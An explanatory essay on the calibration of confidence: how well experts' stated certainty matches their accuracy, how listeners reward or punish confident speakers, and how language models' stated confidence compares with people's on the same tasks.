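Confidence was more useful in *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience in Facial Melanoma* (2025), a European study in which clinicians diagnosed skin lesions from images. With a broad mix of possible diagnoses, they were right 49 percent of the time overall and 53 percent when they were mildly or very confident. When they only had to tell melanoma from benign lesions, the figures were 71 and 78 percent. The overall figures include the confident answers, so the gap between confident and unconfident answers must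 have been larger. Experience barely mattered. On the broad mix, clinicians with more than eight years of practice were right 49 percent of the time, and those with less than one year were right 48 percent.

In *Periodontal precision* (2025), dentists and students who were more confident than others about classifying gum disease also tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.36 across people. Average confidence varied little from case to case, so confidence would be less useful for deciding which of a particular dentist's diagnoses to check.

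Lawyers predict outcomes they are also trying to influence. In *Insightful or Wishful*, Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues (2010) asked American lawyers with a case due for trial to name the least they would count as a win and to estimate their chance of getting at least that. After the cases ended, the researchers interviewed 481 of them again. These lawyers' average confidence had been 64 percent, and 56 percent of them had met or exceeded their goal.

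The average gap was modest, but the gaps were larger among the least and most confident lawyers. UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds* reports that the 65 least confident lawyers gave themselves a 27 percent chance on average and succeeded 48 percent of the time, while those who were 86 to 100 percent confident succeeded only 70 percent of the time. The most confident group still succeeded more often than the least confident one, which contradicts co-author Elizabeth Loftus's statement in the same article that lawyers were more likely to fall short of their goals the more confident they were. Only their overconfidence grew. A client should therefore prefer a case about which the lawyer is 90 percent sure, but shouldn't expect a 90 percent chance of winning it.

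In research published in 2005, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that political experts were also overconfident. He collected forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. The experts did better than undergraduates but no better than attentive newspaper readers, and simple statistical models beat even the best of them. Mandel and Barnes compared them with the Canadian analysts by calculating the share of the variation in outcomes that each group's forecasts explained, which is discrimination divided by base uncertainty. That share was about 20 percent for Tetlock's best forecasters and 76 percent for the analysts.

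Economists may have the largest gap between confidence and accuracy. Sandy Campbell and Don Moore examined 16,559 forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has polled economists on growth, inflation and similar figures since 1968. The forecasters were 53 percent confident on average and right 23 percent of the time. When they were 100 percent confident, they were right about two times in three, according to The Irish Times' *Professional forecasters can't forecast* (2024).

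### Two conditions for skilled intuition

Daniel Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein studied how people such as firefighters make good decisions under pressure. In 2009 the two psychologists agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition.

The first is a regular environment, where identifiable cues have a stable relationship with what happens next. A burning building probably shows signs of weakness before it collapses, and a baby with an infection may look subtly ill before the obvious symptoms appear. By contrast, public information helps little in predicting a company's share price, because the price already reflects it. A regular environment can still involve chance, as in poker, where players don't know the next card but good play reliably improves their odds.

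The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself, and each new case would have made him more confident in his predictions.

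He also illustrates their warning that feeling confident is not evidence of skill. An intuition based on years of relevant practice and one based on a superficial resemblance can feel equally convincing. People tend to feel sure when their information fits together, even if it is flimsy or repetitive. This agrees with Koriat's account, in which people feel sure when the clues that come to mind point the same way.

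More information can raise experts' confidence without making their judgements much more accurate. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making* (2026) describes an experiment in which the psychologist Stuart Oskamp gave clinicians details about a single patient in stages. Their confidence rose substantially with each stage, but their accuracy improved only modestly.

Experts may also be skilled at one part of a job and not at another. Auditors can be good at checking what customers owe a company and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. A person's confidence may be justified on the tasks they have practised and then carry over to tasks they haven't. Kahneman and Klein recommend deciding whether to believe an expert by looking at how regular the environment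 is and what chance the expert has had to learn it.

### How well the conditions fit

The table applies the two conditions to each profession. The middle columns are rough judgements, because nobody has measured regularity on a common scale.

| Profession | Regular environment? | Feedback | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather forecasters | Yes, for the next few days | Clear, within days | Well calibrated |
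| Expert bridge players | Yes, with some chance | Clear, within minutes | Well calibrated |
| Doctors | Fairly | Often late or missing | Mostly overconfident |
| Lawyers | Partly | Slow, and blurred by settlements | Overconfident |
| Political experts | Hardly, over several years | Late and open to dispute | Overconfident |
| Economists | More so within a year than beyond it | Regular | Overconfident |
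| Intelligence analysts | Partly, over months | No systematic scoring | Underconfident |

Weather forecasters and bridge players meet both conditions, and political experts making long-range forecasts meet neither. Lawyers also fit this pattern fairly well. In the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues, 59 percent of cases settled, so the lawyers in those cases never found out what a court would have decided. Mandel and Barnes point out that doctors and lawyers also try to bring about the outcome they predict. A doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to ask whether her diagnosis was correct.

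Kahneman and Klein were writing about skill, though, which is different from calibration. Someone who gives a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated, even though nobody can predict the toss. Tetlock's experts could likewise have kept their probabilities close to how often such events had happened in the past. An unpredictable environment explains why they were often wrong, but not why they expected to be right. To correct that expectation, they would have needed to learn from feedback how often their earlier forecasts had failed.

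The economists are a difficult case because they get regular feedback and are still overconfident. Part of the reason may be how far ahead they look. Axios' *Forecasters get more overconfident the further into the future they look* (2024) describes an analysis of the economists' forecasts from 1982 to 2022 by the economist Marco Del Negro. Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's blog, reports that the uncertainty they stated was on average in line with the size of their errors for forecasts of up to a year, but not for longer ones. An economist who forecasts two years ahead has to wait two years for each result, and by then the economy may have changed.

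Another part may come from the way the survey asks the question. Economists divide 100 percent among several ranges, such as growth of 1 to 2 percent or 2 to 3 percent. Soll, Palley and colleagues, in *Overconfidence in probability distributions*, argue that people who do this spread the probability too narrowly to allow for what they don't know, including where the middle should be. They know they lack this knowledge but don't know how to account for that in their answers. Adam, Kuang and Xie (2025), in *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts*, blame too much trust in private information, which other people don't have. An economist with too much trust in hers could see a forecast fail and still rely on her private information the next time.

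The Canadian analysts are an exception in the other direction. They did very well, even though intelligence agencies seldom score their forecasts and an older review cited by Kahneman and Klein put intelligence analysts among the professions with poor judgement. Their questions may have been easier, since they largely chose what to forecast and looked only months ahead. Tetlock gave his experts a fixed set of questions, some of which covered years. But easier questions don't seem to explain the whole result, because the follow-up found that forecasts were as good among the reports' key judgements as elsewhere.

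Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability matters more. The analysts had to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers, while Tetlock's experts knew that he would analyse theirs anonymously. Review by managers and colleagues may also have caught errors before a report went out. This is plausible, but the study did not compare these analysts with any who worked without review.

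Doctors only partly meet the conditions for trustworthy confidence. Medicine is fairly regular and they see many patients, but they don't all get much practice with the disease they are diagnosing. Family doctors see many ear infections, for example, but dentists see few oral cancers. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (2025), a study of ear infections, the most experienced doctors were both the most accurate and the most confident. Calibration probably varies too much among doctors for a single verdict to cover them all.

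### When caution pays

A well-calibrated expert may still have reasons to state a probability she doesn't believe. A television forecaster, for example, will annoy viewers more if it rains after she said there was little chance of it than if it stays dry after she said rain was fairly likely. Bickel and Kim (2008) compared The Weather Channel's rain probabilities, for the same day and up to nine days ahead, with the rain that fell. Overall, the forecasts overstated the chance of rain. Fear of complaints is one possible reason, although Bickel and Kim attribute errors at the low and high ends of the scale to the channel's forecasting procedure.

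A scoring rule such as the Brier score can remove the reward for this kind of caution, because forecasters expect their best score when they state the probability they believe. A forecaster who thought the chance of rain was 5 percent would have reason to say 5 percent if her employer judged her by her Brier score, but 20 percent if her employer judged her by the number of complaints.

The analysts' underconfidence looks like a response to similar pressure, since an analyst who confidently tells ministers that there will be no war can expect blame if one starts. They were more underconfident about subjects that mattered more to policy. They were also more underconfident about harder subjects, which reverses the hard-easy effect. But they weren't simply playing safe, because they made few forecasts between 40 and 60 percent, where an analyst who only wanted to avoid blame might have put most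 of them.

Mandel and Barnes think underconfidence usually does less harm than overconfidence in intelligence work. It still does some harm. A government that would evacuate its embassy at a 90 percent risk of a coup might keep its staff there after reading "75 percent", even if coups followed nine out of ten such warnings.

Lawyers have different incentives because they argue for one side. Spamann (2024) cites the study by Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues as evidence that lawyers' predictions lean towards their own side. A lawyer may come to believe the case she has prepared, or may have a motive to see it favourably. Spamann notes that in either case the lawyer will plan her strategy around the wrong odds the whole time she works on the case.

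### What improves calibration

Experience alone does not reliably make people better calibrated. In the lawyers' study, those with more than ten years of practice were 63 percent confident and met their goals 55 percent of the time, compared with 65 and 57 percent for the others. Among the Canadian analysts, senior staff were better than juniors at discrimination (an area under the curve of 0.95 against 0.91), but the two groups were similarly underconfident.

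Practice in assigning probabilities helps. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave volunteers feedback on how well their stated probabilities matched their results, and their calibration improved. Three sessions produced the same pattern of learning as a longer course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, so a doctor who practises on quiz questions might be no better calibrated when diagnosing pneumonia. About a third of the volunteers already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

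The largest test of training and teamwork was the Good Judgment Project, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that entered a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence community. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes its first two years, in which 743 volunteers made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The volunteers were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. Some were consistently better than others, which is evidence that some people can forecast politics, at least over periods short enough for a tournament.

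Some participants received training in probabilistic reasoning, and some worked in teams that shared information and discussed their reasons. Teams did about 10 percent better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams better than individuals at intelligence analysis, research finds*. Welton Chang and his colleagues later reported that less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over the tournament's four years. These gains are useful but modest, since a 10 percent improvement would lower a Brier score of 0.20 to 0.18. They also combine calibration with discrimination, because a team that shares information may simply know more.

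Kahneman and Klein both favour the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues tried something similar, asking some of the lawyers to list reasons why they might miss their goal before estimating their chances. This did not improve calibration, though the same sort of exercise had helped in quiz experiments. Perhaps lawyers spend so much time preparing for the other side's arguments that another list adds little.

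An organisation can also correct its experts' forecasts afterwards. Mandel and Barnes did this for the Canadian analysts by making every forecast more extreme:

new odds = (stated odds)^2.2

The correction changes the odds of a 75 percent forecast from 3 to 1 to about 11 to 1, or 92 percent, and leaves a 50 percent forecast unchanged. It reduced the typical gap between stated probability and actual frequency from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Mandel and Barnes chose the exponent to fit the same forecasts they then corrected, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies not to use the formula without first checking their own records, because it would make overconfident forecasts worse. It could also mislead readers who know the analysts well. A minister who has learned to read "75 percent" as about 90 would correct the forecast a second time unless she knew it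 had already been corrected.

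## How listeners reward and punish confidence

A minister who reads the same analysts for years can learn how often their "75 percent" forecasts come true. Most listeners have no such record, so they tend to assume that the speaker who sounds surer knows more, a rule of thumb psychologists call the confidence heuristic. It works well as long as people sound sure only when they have good reason to, but a speaker who wants to persuade has a motive to sound sure all the time.

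Thomas and McFadyen proposed the confidence heuristic in 1995 for people who want the same outcome but have different information. Two friends choosing a restaurant both want a good meal, but only one has heard what the food is like. If each sounds as sure as their information justifies, and the less sure one gives way, they will probably end up at the better restaurant without discussing their reasons. The theory doesn't cover a used-car dealer who promises that a car has five good years left, because the dealer knows more than the customer but wants a different outcome.

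### How far confidence persuades

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other overconfident. In all three experiments, students tended to prefer the overconfident one. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two thirds of the students would rather have hired the overconfident adviser. Students also thought an adviser had made more correct predictions when the adviser sounded surer.

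Suppose both advisers are right about 16 of the 24 stocks, and one says "67 percent" about every prediction while the other says "95 percent". Their Brier scores are 0.22 and 0.30, so the more cautious adviser gives better probabilities. But a client who notices only which stocks each adviser expected to rise will have no basis for choosing between them except how sure they sounded.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that reflective thinkers see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when other cues suggest that the outcome is easy to predict. Advisers can also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next, even if this lowers their average confidence. It is sensible to look for this variation, since Colin's unvarying "70 percent" was of little use in the quiz.

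Thomas and McFadyen's theory also requires better-informed people to sound surer. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*, Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and whether that confidence persuades others. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to find a culprit among nine photographs. Each had a composite picture that the partner couldn't see. On most trials, one composite was a good likeness of the culprit and the other resembled nobody in particular. After talking for up to two minutes, each student chose a face. Each earned 40 pence if both chose the culprit, 20 pence if both chose the same wrong face, and nothing if they disagreed.

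The partner with the good composite prevailed in 61 percent of trials and the partner with the poor one in 32 percent. People with poor composites picked the culprit only 7 percent of the time in an earlier test without discussion, but 60 percent of the time after talking to a partner with a good composite.

The pairs judging faces had a lot to discuss besides confidence, such as ears and earrings. Pulford and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which 82 students judged which of two shapes was closer in size to a third. The better-informed partner now prevailed in 86 percent of trials and the other in 8 percent. The figures were almost the same in a third experiment, with 78 students, whether partners talked face to face or typed messages from separate rooms. The researchers had expected typing to weaken the effect because it removes tone of voice and facial expression.

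People seem to have relied on timing in place of some of those cues. Partners with better information suggested an answer first in 73 percent of trials. People who often suggested an answer first were more persuasive, even when their information was poor. Among people with poor information, those who described themselves as dominant were also more persuasive, so trusting whoever answered first sometimes favoured a forceful partner over a knowledgeable one.

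Pulford and colleagues manipulated how much people knew, not how confident they sounded. They found that the better-informed partner usually wins the argument, but confidence may not be the only reason. Experiments on advisers and witnesses can separate the effects of confidence and knowledge because the researchers script what the speaker says.

### When a confident witness makes a mistake

Real and mock jurors are more likely to believe a witness who appears confident, as Jarrett (2007) notes in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. The study he was reporting on, *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), tested whether people still trust a confident witness who makes a mistake. Forty-eight students each read one of four versions of a trial transcript about a theft on a university campus. The main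 witness was either absolutely sure of his testimony or admitted some uncertainty. In half the versions he also made an error, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said.

Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain witness when there was no error, but less credible when there was one. The uncertain witness who made a mistake was about as likely to bring a guilty verdict as the confident witness who made none, though this comparison is rough because each version had only about a dozen readers.

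In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the less confident one more credible. These mistakes had nothing to do with the accident, so people were apparently using them to judge how far to trust each witness's confidence in general.

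Elizabeth Tenney and two colleagues proposed in 2008 that people presume speakers are well calibrated until they learn otherwise. On this view, listeners reasonably believe a confident stranger at first, then reconsider if they discover that the stranger was confident and wrong. People seem to learn this skill as they grow up. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* reports that children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge speakers, but only adults lost trust in speakers whose confidence poorly predicted their accuracy.

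Listeners also seem to consider whether a speaker had good reason to be confident. In other experiments, confident speakers regained trust after being wrong if their evidence had been strong, and lost trust despite being right if their evidence had been weak.

Jurors in a real trial may never get the chance to revise their first impression of a witness. A witness who has picked the wrong man can still describe the room and the time of the crime correctly, so the defence has no mistake in the rest of her testimony to expose. If feedback since the lineup has made her certain, jurors will presume that her certainty is justified.

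### Confidence as a commitment

Vullioud, Clément and colleagues (2017) argue in *Confidence as an expression of commitment* that people who sound sure commit themselves to a message, and so accept a penalty if it proves unreliable. The penalty may be only a loss of reputation, but it gives listeners a reason to believe confident speakers, as with any honest signal that harms those who fake it.

In one set of experiments, participants received the same advice from a confident speaker and an unconfident one, and were more likely to follow the confident speaker. After the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident speaker more.

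Vullioud and colleagues also tested whether listeners lose trust because a speaker committed to bad advice or only because the advice disappointed them. They had people choose between speakers who differed in competence rather than confidence. People followed the more competent speaker and the advice again proved bad, but this speaker lost less trust than the confident one had. Similarly, a specialist who makes a tentative suggestion has not guaranteed it, so a patient who follows it because of her expertise has less reason to blame her if it is wrong.

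### Whether listeners check

An adviser's confidence is worth little to listeners if nobody finds out when the adviser is wrong. In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) varied how easily people could discover an adviser's mistakes. Participants estimated strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, and could win prizes for accuracy. After each estimate, a fictional adviser gave a ten-pound range and a confidence level, which averaged 95 percent for some advisers and 30 percent for others. Each adviser was right about either all or none of the first five photographs.

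In the first study, 184 participants learned the true weight after each of those five photographs. Sounding sure slightly raised accurate advisers' average credibility rating, from 3.67 to 4.00, and lowered inaccurate advisers' rating from 2.84 to 2.23.

The second study, with 377 people, added conditions in which participants learned nothing about the adviser's accuracy or had to pay one lottery ticket per photograph to find out. Sah and colleagues measured influence by how far people moved toward the advice:

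influence = distance between first and final estimate / distance between first estimate and advice

A value of 0 means that someone ignored the adviser, and 1 means that they adopted the advice completely.

| Information about the adviser's accuracy | Influence of confident advisers | Influence of unconfident advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

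The gap in the first row is small enough that it could be due to chance. When the information was free, people followed accurate advisers and largely ignored how sure they sounded. When it cost something or was unavailable, people followed confident advisers more, and the advisers' actual accuracy made no reliable difference.

Participants also checked confident advisers less often. Those who could pay for information did so for an average of 1.58 photographs out of five when the adviser sounded unsure, but only 0.63 when the adviser sounded sure. Participants who never paid were much more influenced by confident advisers than by unconfident ones (0.83 against 0.42), while those who paid at least once were influenced equally by both. People chose whether to pay, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, if sounding sure discourages people from checking, overconfident advisers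 are less likely to be found out.

### Confidence shown by manner

Speakers can also avoid the penalty by not saying how sure they are. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, asked 444 people online to choose a partner for a game of guessing emotions from faces. The participants' pay depended partly on the partner's score. Some read that one candidate was confident he had beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round, while the other thought he had probably scored below average. Others watched videos of the candidates talking about topics such as where they came from. One candidate sprawled across the chairs and spoke boldly, while the other hunched forward and spoke timidly.

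At first, 68 percent of participants who read the statements and 69 percent of those who watched the videos chose the confident man. After everyone learned that both candidates had scored below average, his support fell to 40 percent among the readers but only to 67 percent among the viewers. The pattern was much the same when the candidates were women and when participants met the candidates in person.

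Tenney and colleagues attribute this to plausible deniability. A candidate who showed confidence only in how he sat and spoke can later say that he never expected to do well. In another experiment, both candidates made this denial, and people found the confident candidate's much more believable if he had shown his confidence through his manner than if he had stated it.

The man in the video may not have been overconfident about the game, since he was talking about himself. To address this, the researchers showed viewers identical videos of men tapping at a tablet, telling some that the men were doing the practice round and others that they were rating products. After the poor scores came out, 47 percent of the first group still chose the confident man, compared with 63 percent of the second. His confident manner lost its advantage when viewers could link it to the task he had failed. Even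 then, their preference for the cautious man was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

### How pairs combine their confidence

People who decide together have less reason to bluff, because one partner's overconfidence hurts both. In a 2010 study by Bahador Bahrami and his colleagues, pairs of people each looked at two brief displays of striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with slightly higher contrast. When they disagreed, they talked and settled on a joint answer.

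Bahrami's model assumes that partners tell each other how strong their impression is compared with the usual random noise in their own perception. They then go with the stronger one. If s is a person's sensitivity, meaning how well they detect small differences in contrast, then

sensitivity of the pair = (s₁ + s₂) / √2

Combining the two reports adds the partners' sensitivities, but their errors partly cancel, so the noise grows only by a factor of √2. If the partners are equally sensitive, the pair is about 1.41 times as sensitive as either one alone. If each partner alone would be right 84 percent of the time, the pair should be right about 92 percent of the time.

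The pair beats its better member only if the weaker one has at least √2 − 1, or about 41 percent, of the better one's sensitivity. If the better partner is right 84 percent of the time alone and the weaker one has only 20 percent of that partner's sensitivity, the weaker one would be right 58 percent of the time alone, and the pair about 80 percent. The pair does worse than its better member because the weaker partner's strongest impressions are mostly noise, but that person reports them as confidently as the better partner reports strong impressions that are much more likely to be right.

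Much as the model predicts, partners with similar eyesight did better together than the better one did alone, and partners with very different eyesight did worse. Pulford and colleagues note that pairs needed to communicate to gain anything, but didn't need to learn which answers had been right.

Partners also need to mean similar things by the same words to combine their confidence well. In 2012, Riccardo Fusaroli and his colleagues examined how pairs talked during this kind of task. Pairs did better the more they converged on a shared vocabulary for the task, especially for how sure they were. Copying each other's language more broadly did not help.

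In 2017 Dan Bang and his colleagues found that partners also match each other's average confidence. Matching makes sense when partners have similar ability, as in Bang's later experiment with moving dots, but it causes errors when one partner is much better.

If an expert is right 90 percent of the time on two-choice questions, a novice is right 60 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will both be right 54 percent of the time and disagree 42 percent of the time. The expert will be right in about six of every seven disagreements. But if matching lets each partner win half of the disagreements, regardless of who is right, the pair will be right only 75 percent of the time. This can happen even if the novice isn't bluffing and has only adopted the expert's way of speaking.

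### What keeps confidence honest

When speakers gain by persuading, whether their confidence stays informative depends on three things: whether someone checks the claim, whether listeners remember who made it, and whether a mistake costs the speaker enough trust. In a simple model, sounding sure pays if

gain from persuading > chance of being wrong × chance of a check × chance that listeners remember × loss if caught

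Suppose speakers lose ten times as much from being caught wrong as they gain from sounding sure. If listeners check and remember everything, speakers benefit from sounding sure only when their chance of being wrong is below 10 percent, so a sure tone is good evidence that they are right. In Sah and colleagues' experiment, people who had to pay for information checked confident advisers only about 13 percent of the time. At that rate, even a speaker with a 75 percent chance of being wrong would gain by sounding sure.

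Fact-checking may not be enough to make experts admit ignorance. Backus and Little (2018) model experts who want to seem competent. Incompetent experts are more likely to lack an answer, so saying "I don't know" harms an expert's reputation. In the model, the threat of later fact-checking alone never gets experts to say it, because a guess may turn out to be right, whereas admitting ignorance makes an expert look less competent at once. Experts in the model have more room to be honest when it accounts for the problem's difficulty, since even good experts can't answer some questions.

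A listener can sometimes easily check one-off advice from a stranger, but can rarely do anything about a mistake. A tourist who follows a passer-by's confident directions will soon find out whether the station is there, but by then the passer-by has gone. Such directions are probably honest mainly because the passer-by gains nothing by misleading anyone. A salesman on commission does gain by misleading customers, and if he won't see the customer again, he loses nothing by sounding certain unless his employer hears about it or the customer posts a review.

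Speakers who expect to give advice again have more reason to be careful. Cooper, Hamman and Weber (2020), in *Fool Me Once*, set up a joint venture in which a leader knew more than the followers about the likely returns and could recommend investing. Leaders sometimes held back a recommendation that might have profited them, to protect their credibility.

Public figures have long records, and journalists check many of their claims, so if their overconfidence goes unpunished, the reason is more likely to be a weak penalty than undetected mistakes. Tenney and colleagues describe earlier research by Jessica Kennedy, Cameron Anderson and Don Moore, in which members of a group saw clear evidence of how well each person had done. Overconfident people still ended up with no lower status than those who had judged themselves accurately. The overconfident people had shown their confidence mainly through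 voice and posture, as politicians often do. A public figure can also dismiss a fact-check as fake news, and supporters who believe this will see no mistake to punish. Tenney and colleagues suggest that this also creates plausible deniability, but they did not test it on real politicians.

The threat of a penalty also works only on speakers who think they might be wrong. In *Deception and Self-Deception*, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2017) told half of their participants that they could earn money by convincing others that they had done well on a test. These participants then became more confident in private about how well they had done. A speaker who has persuaded himself expects no penalty and gives listeners no signs of a bluff to detect.

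Listeners can make a penalty for misplaced confidence more likely by asking for a specific claim. A salesman who only sounds cheerful about an old boiler can later deny having promised anything, but if he writes "at least 90 percent likely to last until April" on the receipt, the buyer can check the claim in the spring and show the receipt to the next customer.

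## Language models and people on the same measures

Researchers have asked dozens of language models to state their confidence as a number and compared those numbers with how often the models are right. Like people, the models are usually overconfident. It is harder to say whether people or models are more overconfident, because few researchers have given both the same task. Most of the figures also come from models that companies released between 2022 and 2025 and have since replaced.

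### What a fair comparison needs

A model's stated confidence can depend heavily on how a researcher asks for it. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for its confidence on 100 hard factual questions in three ways. It got between 31 and 36 percent right. Its average confidence was 87 percent when it rated each answer as it gave it, 78 percent when it answered a batch of questions and then estimated its score, and 25 percent when it only estimated how many questions it could answer, without answering any. GPT-4o was therefore extremely overconfident or somewhat underconfident depending on the request, so comparing people with models requires giving both the same request and the same answer scale.

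Models and people also need to answer the same questions. Xu and colleagues concluded that models adjust their confidence to difficulty less than people do, but their human data came from Moore and Healy's quizzes. They could not obtain those quiz questions, so they gave the models multiple-choice science questions instead. Moore and Healy's participants averaged 0.71 out of ten on the hard quizzes, whereas guessing among four options would earn 2.5 on average. The conclusion may be right, but results from such different tests are weak evidence for it.

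The same questions can still be harder for people than for a model, or the reverse. If people get half of a quiz right and a model gets 80 percent right, the hard-easy effect will make the people look more overconfident, even if they judge their own answers just as well as the model does. A researcher could give the model harder questions to match their accuracy, but then people and the model would be taking different tests. It helps to check whether the same items are hard for both. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports such a check on 160 puzzles about inferring explanations. People got 85 percent right on puzzles that at least three quarters of the models solved, and 49 percent on those that at least three quarters of the models failed.

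A number is only one way to express confidence. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compares hedges such as "might", answers of "I don't know", and scores from 1 to 5. Its test uses short stories that either settle a yes-or-no question or leave it open, so the researchers know which answers should express doubt. Studies that collect only numbers can lose doubt expressed in words. Michael and colleagues discarded 54 responses in which a model answered "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

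### People and chatbots on the same tasks

*Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a fair comparison. In five studies between late 2023 and early 2025, the researchers gave online volunteers and free chatbots the same questions and asked both for the same ratings. They paid the volunteers small bonuses for right answers and for accurate estimates of their own scores.

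Two of the studies were about predictions. In the first, 502 people picked the winners of American football games. They expected to get 59 percent right and got 61 percent. ChatGPT-3.5 estimated 67 percent and got 66, while Google's Bard estimated 66 percent and got 57. In the second, 106 people predicted the winners of nine Oscars in 2024. They expected to get 4.3 right on average and got 3.7. Gemini 1.0 Ultra's average estimate and average score were both 6.1. The chatbots made their football predictions only once a week for about ten weeks, so their football figures come from few trials.

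The other three studies used questions that already had answers. Participants had 15 seconds to name what each of 20 quick sketches showed. They answered 22 two-choice trivia questions, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season (69 did). They also answered 30 two-choice questions about an unnamed university, such as whether the women's basketball team had better grades than the men's. Participants estimated their scores before and after each task.

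| Participants | Correct answers | Estimate before | Estimate after | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sketches (out of 20)** | | | | |
| 164 people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 | 0.79 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 0.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 | 0.74 |
| **Trivia (out of 22)** | | | | |
| 110 people | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 | 0.50 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 | 0.57 |
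| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 | 0.62 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 0.65 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 | 0.48 |
| **University (out of 30)** | | | | |
| 110 people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 | 0.52 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 0.54 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 | 0.58 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 | 0.52 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 | 0.54 |

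People lowered their estimates after each task, while ChatGPT and Gemini raised theirs. Gemini 1.5 Flash recognised fewer than one sketch in 20, yet its estimate rose from 10 before the task to 14 afterwards. In Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Trent Cash says people typically predict 18 right answers, get 15, and then estimate that they got about 16.

People did less well in the data than this example suggests. On the trivia questions, their average estimate was about right beforehand but afterward fell below 11, the score expected from guessing. Cash and colleagues also measured how far each person's estimate was from that person's own score. This error clearly shrank only for the sketches, from 2.95 to 2.36. It shrank slightly on the university questions, possibly by chance, and not at all on the trivia. People probably learn more from a sketch, because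 they notice whether they could make sense of it, than from guessing about home runs. Claude Haiku 3.5's estimates of its own performance became more accurate on both of its tasks, so some models can adjust too.

A group's average estimate can also be accurate when individual estimates are far off. As a group, people predicted their trivia score almost exactly, but the typical person was wrong by 3.5 questions out of 22. Claude Sonnet 3.5 underestimated its score by about two questions on average, and its typical error was also about two. Sonnet's estimate of its own score was therefore typically a better guide than a single person's estimate of theirs. Across the five studies, Cash and colleagues made 24 such comparisons. The models' errors were smaller than people's in 13, larger in 7 and about the same in 4.

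Neither people nor models were good at telling right answers from wrong ones, except on the sketches. On the trivia questions, people's confidence was no better than chance, so a model could beat them and still be of little use. Those questions were unusual because the researchers had designed them to be hard to look up. People had reached 0.67 on Koriat's randomly drawn questions about countries.

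The areas in the table pool everyone's ratings, which puts people at a disadvantage. Two people who are equally confident may give ratings of "70 percent" and "90 percent", and pooling treats the difference as error, while repeated runs of one model mostly use the scale in the same way. When Cash and colleagues calculated the area separately for each person on the university questions, the human average rose to 0.57, level with Gemini and above the other three models, though only marginally above ChatGPT. The pooled figure is a better guide for someone listening to strangers, and the individual figure for someone who knows the speaker's habits.

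Steyvers and Peters reviewed this and other research and also found that people and models tend to be overconfident and can be about equally good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Similar results can come from different processes. In Cash and colleagues' trivia study, people and models were overconfident on different questions. But on the sketches, ChatGPT-4 and people were overconfident about almost the same words, with a correlation of 0.91.

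### When questions get harder

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence of 88 percent was 9 points above their accuracy, but the gap varied by set. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where they got 59 percent right, and when judging whether answers supplied by the researchers were true or invented. On science trivia and reading comprehension, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident.

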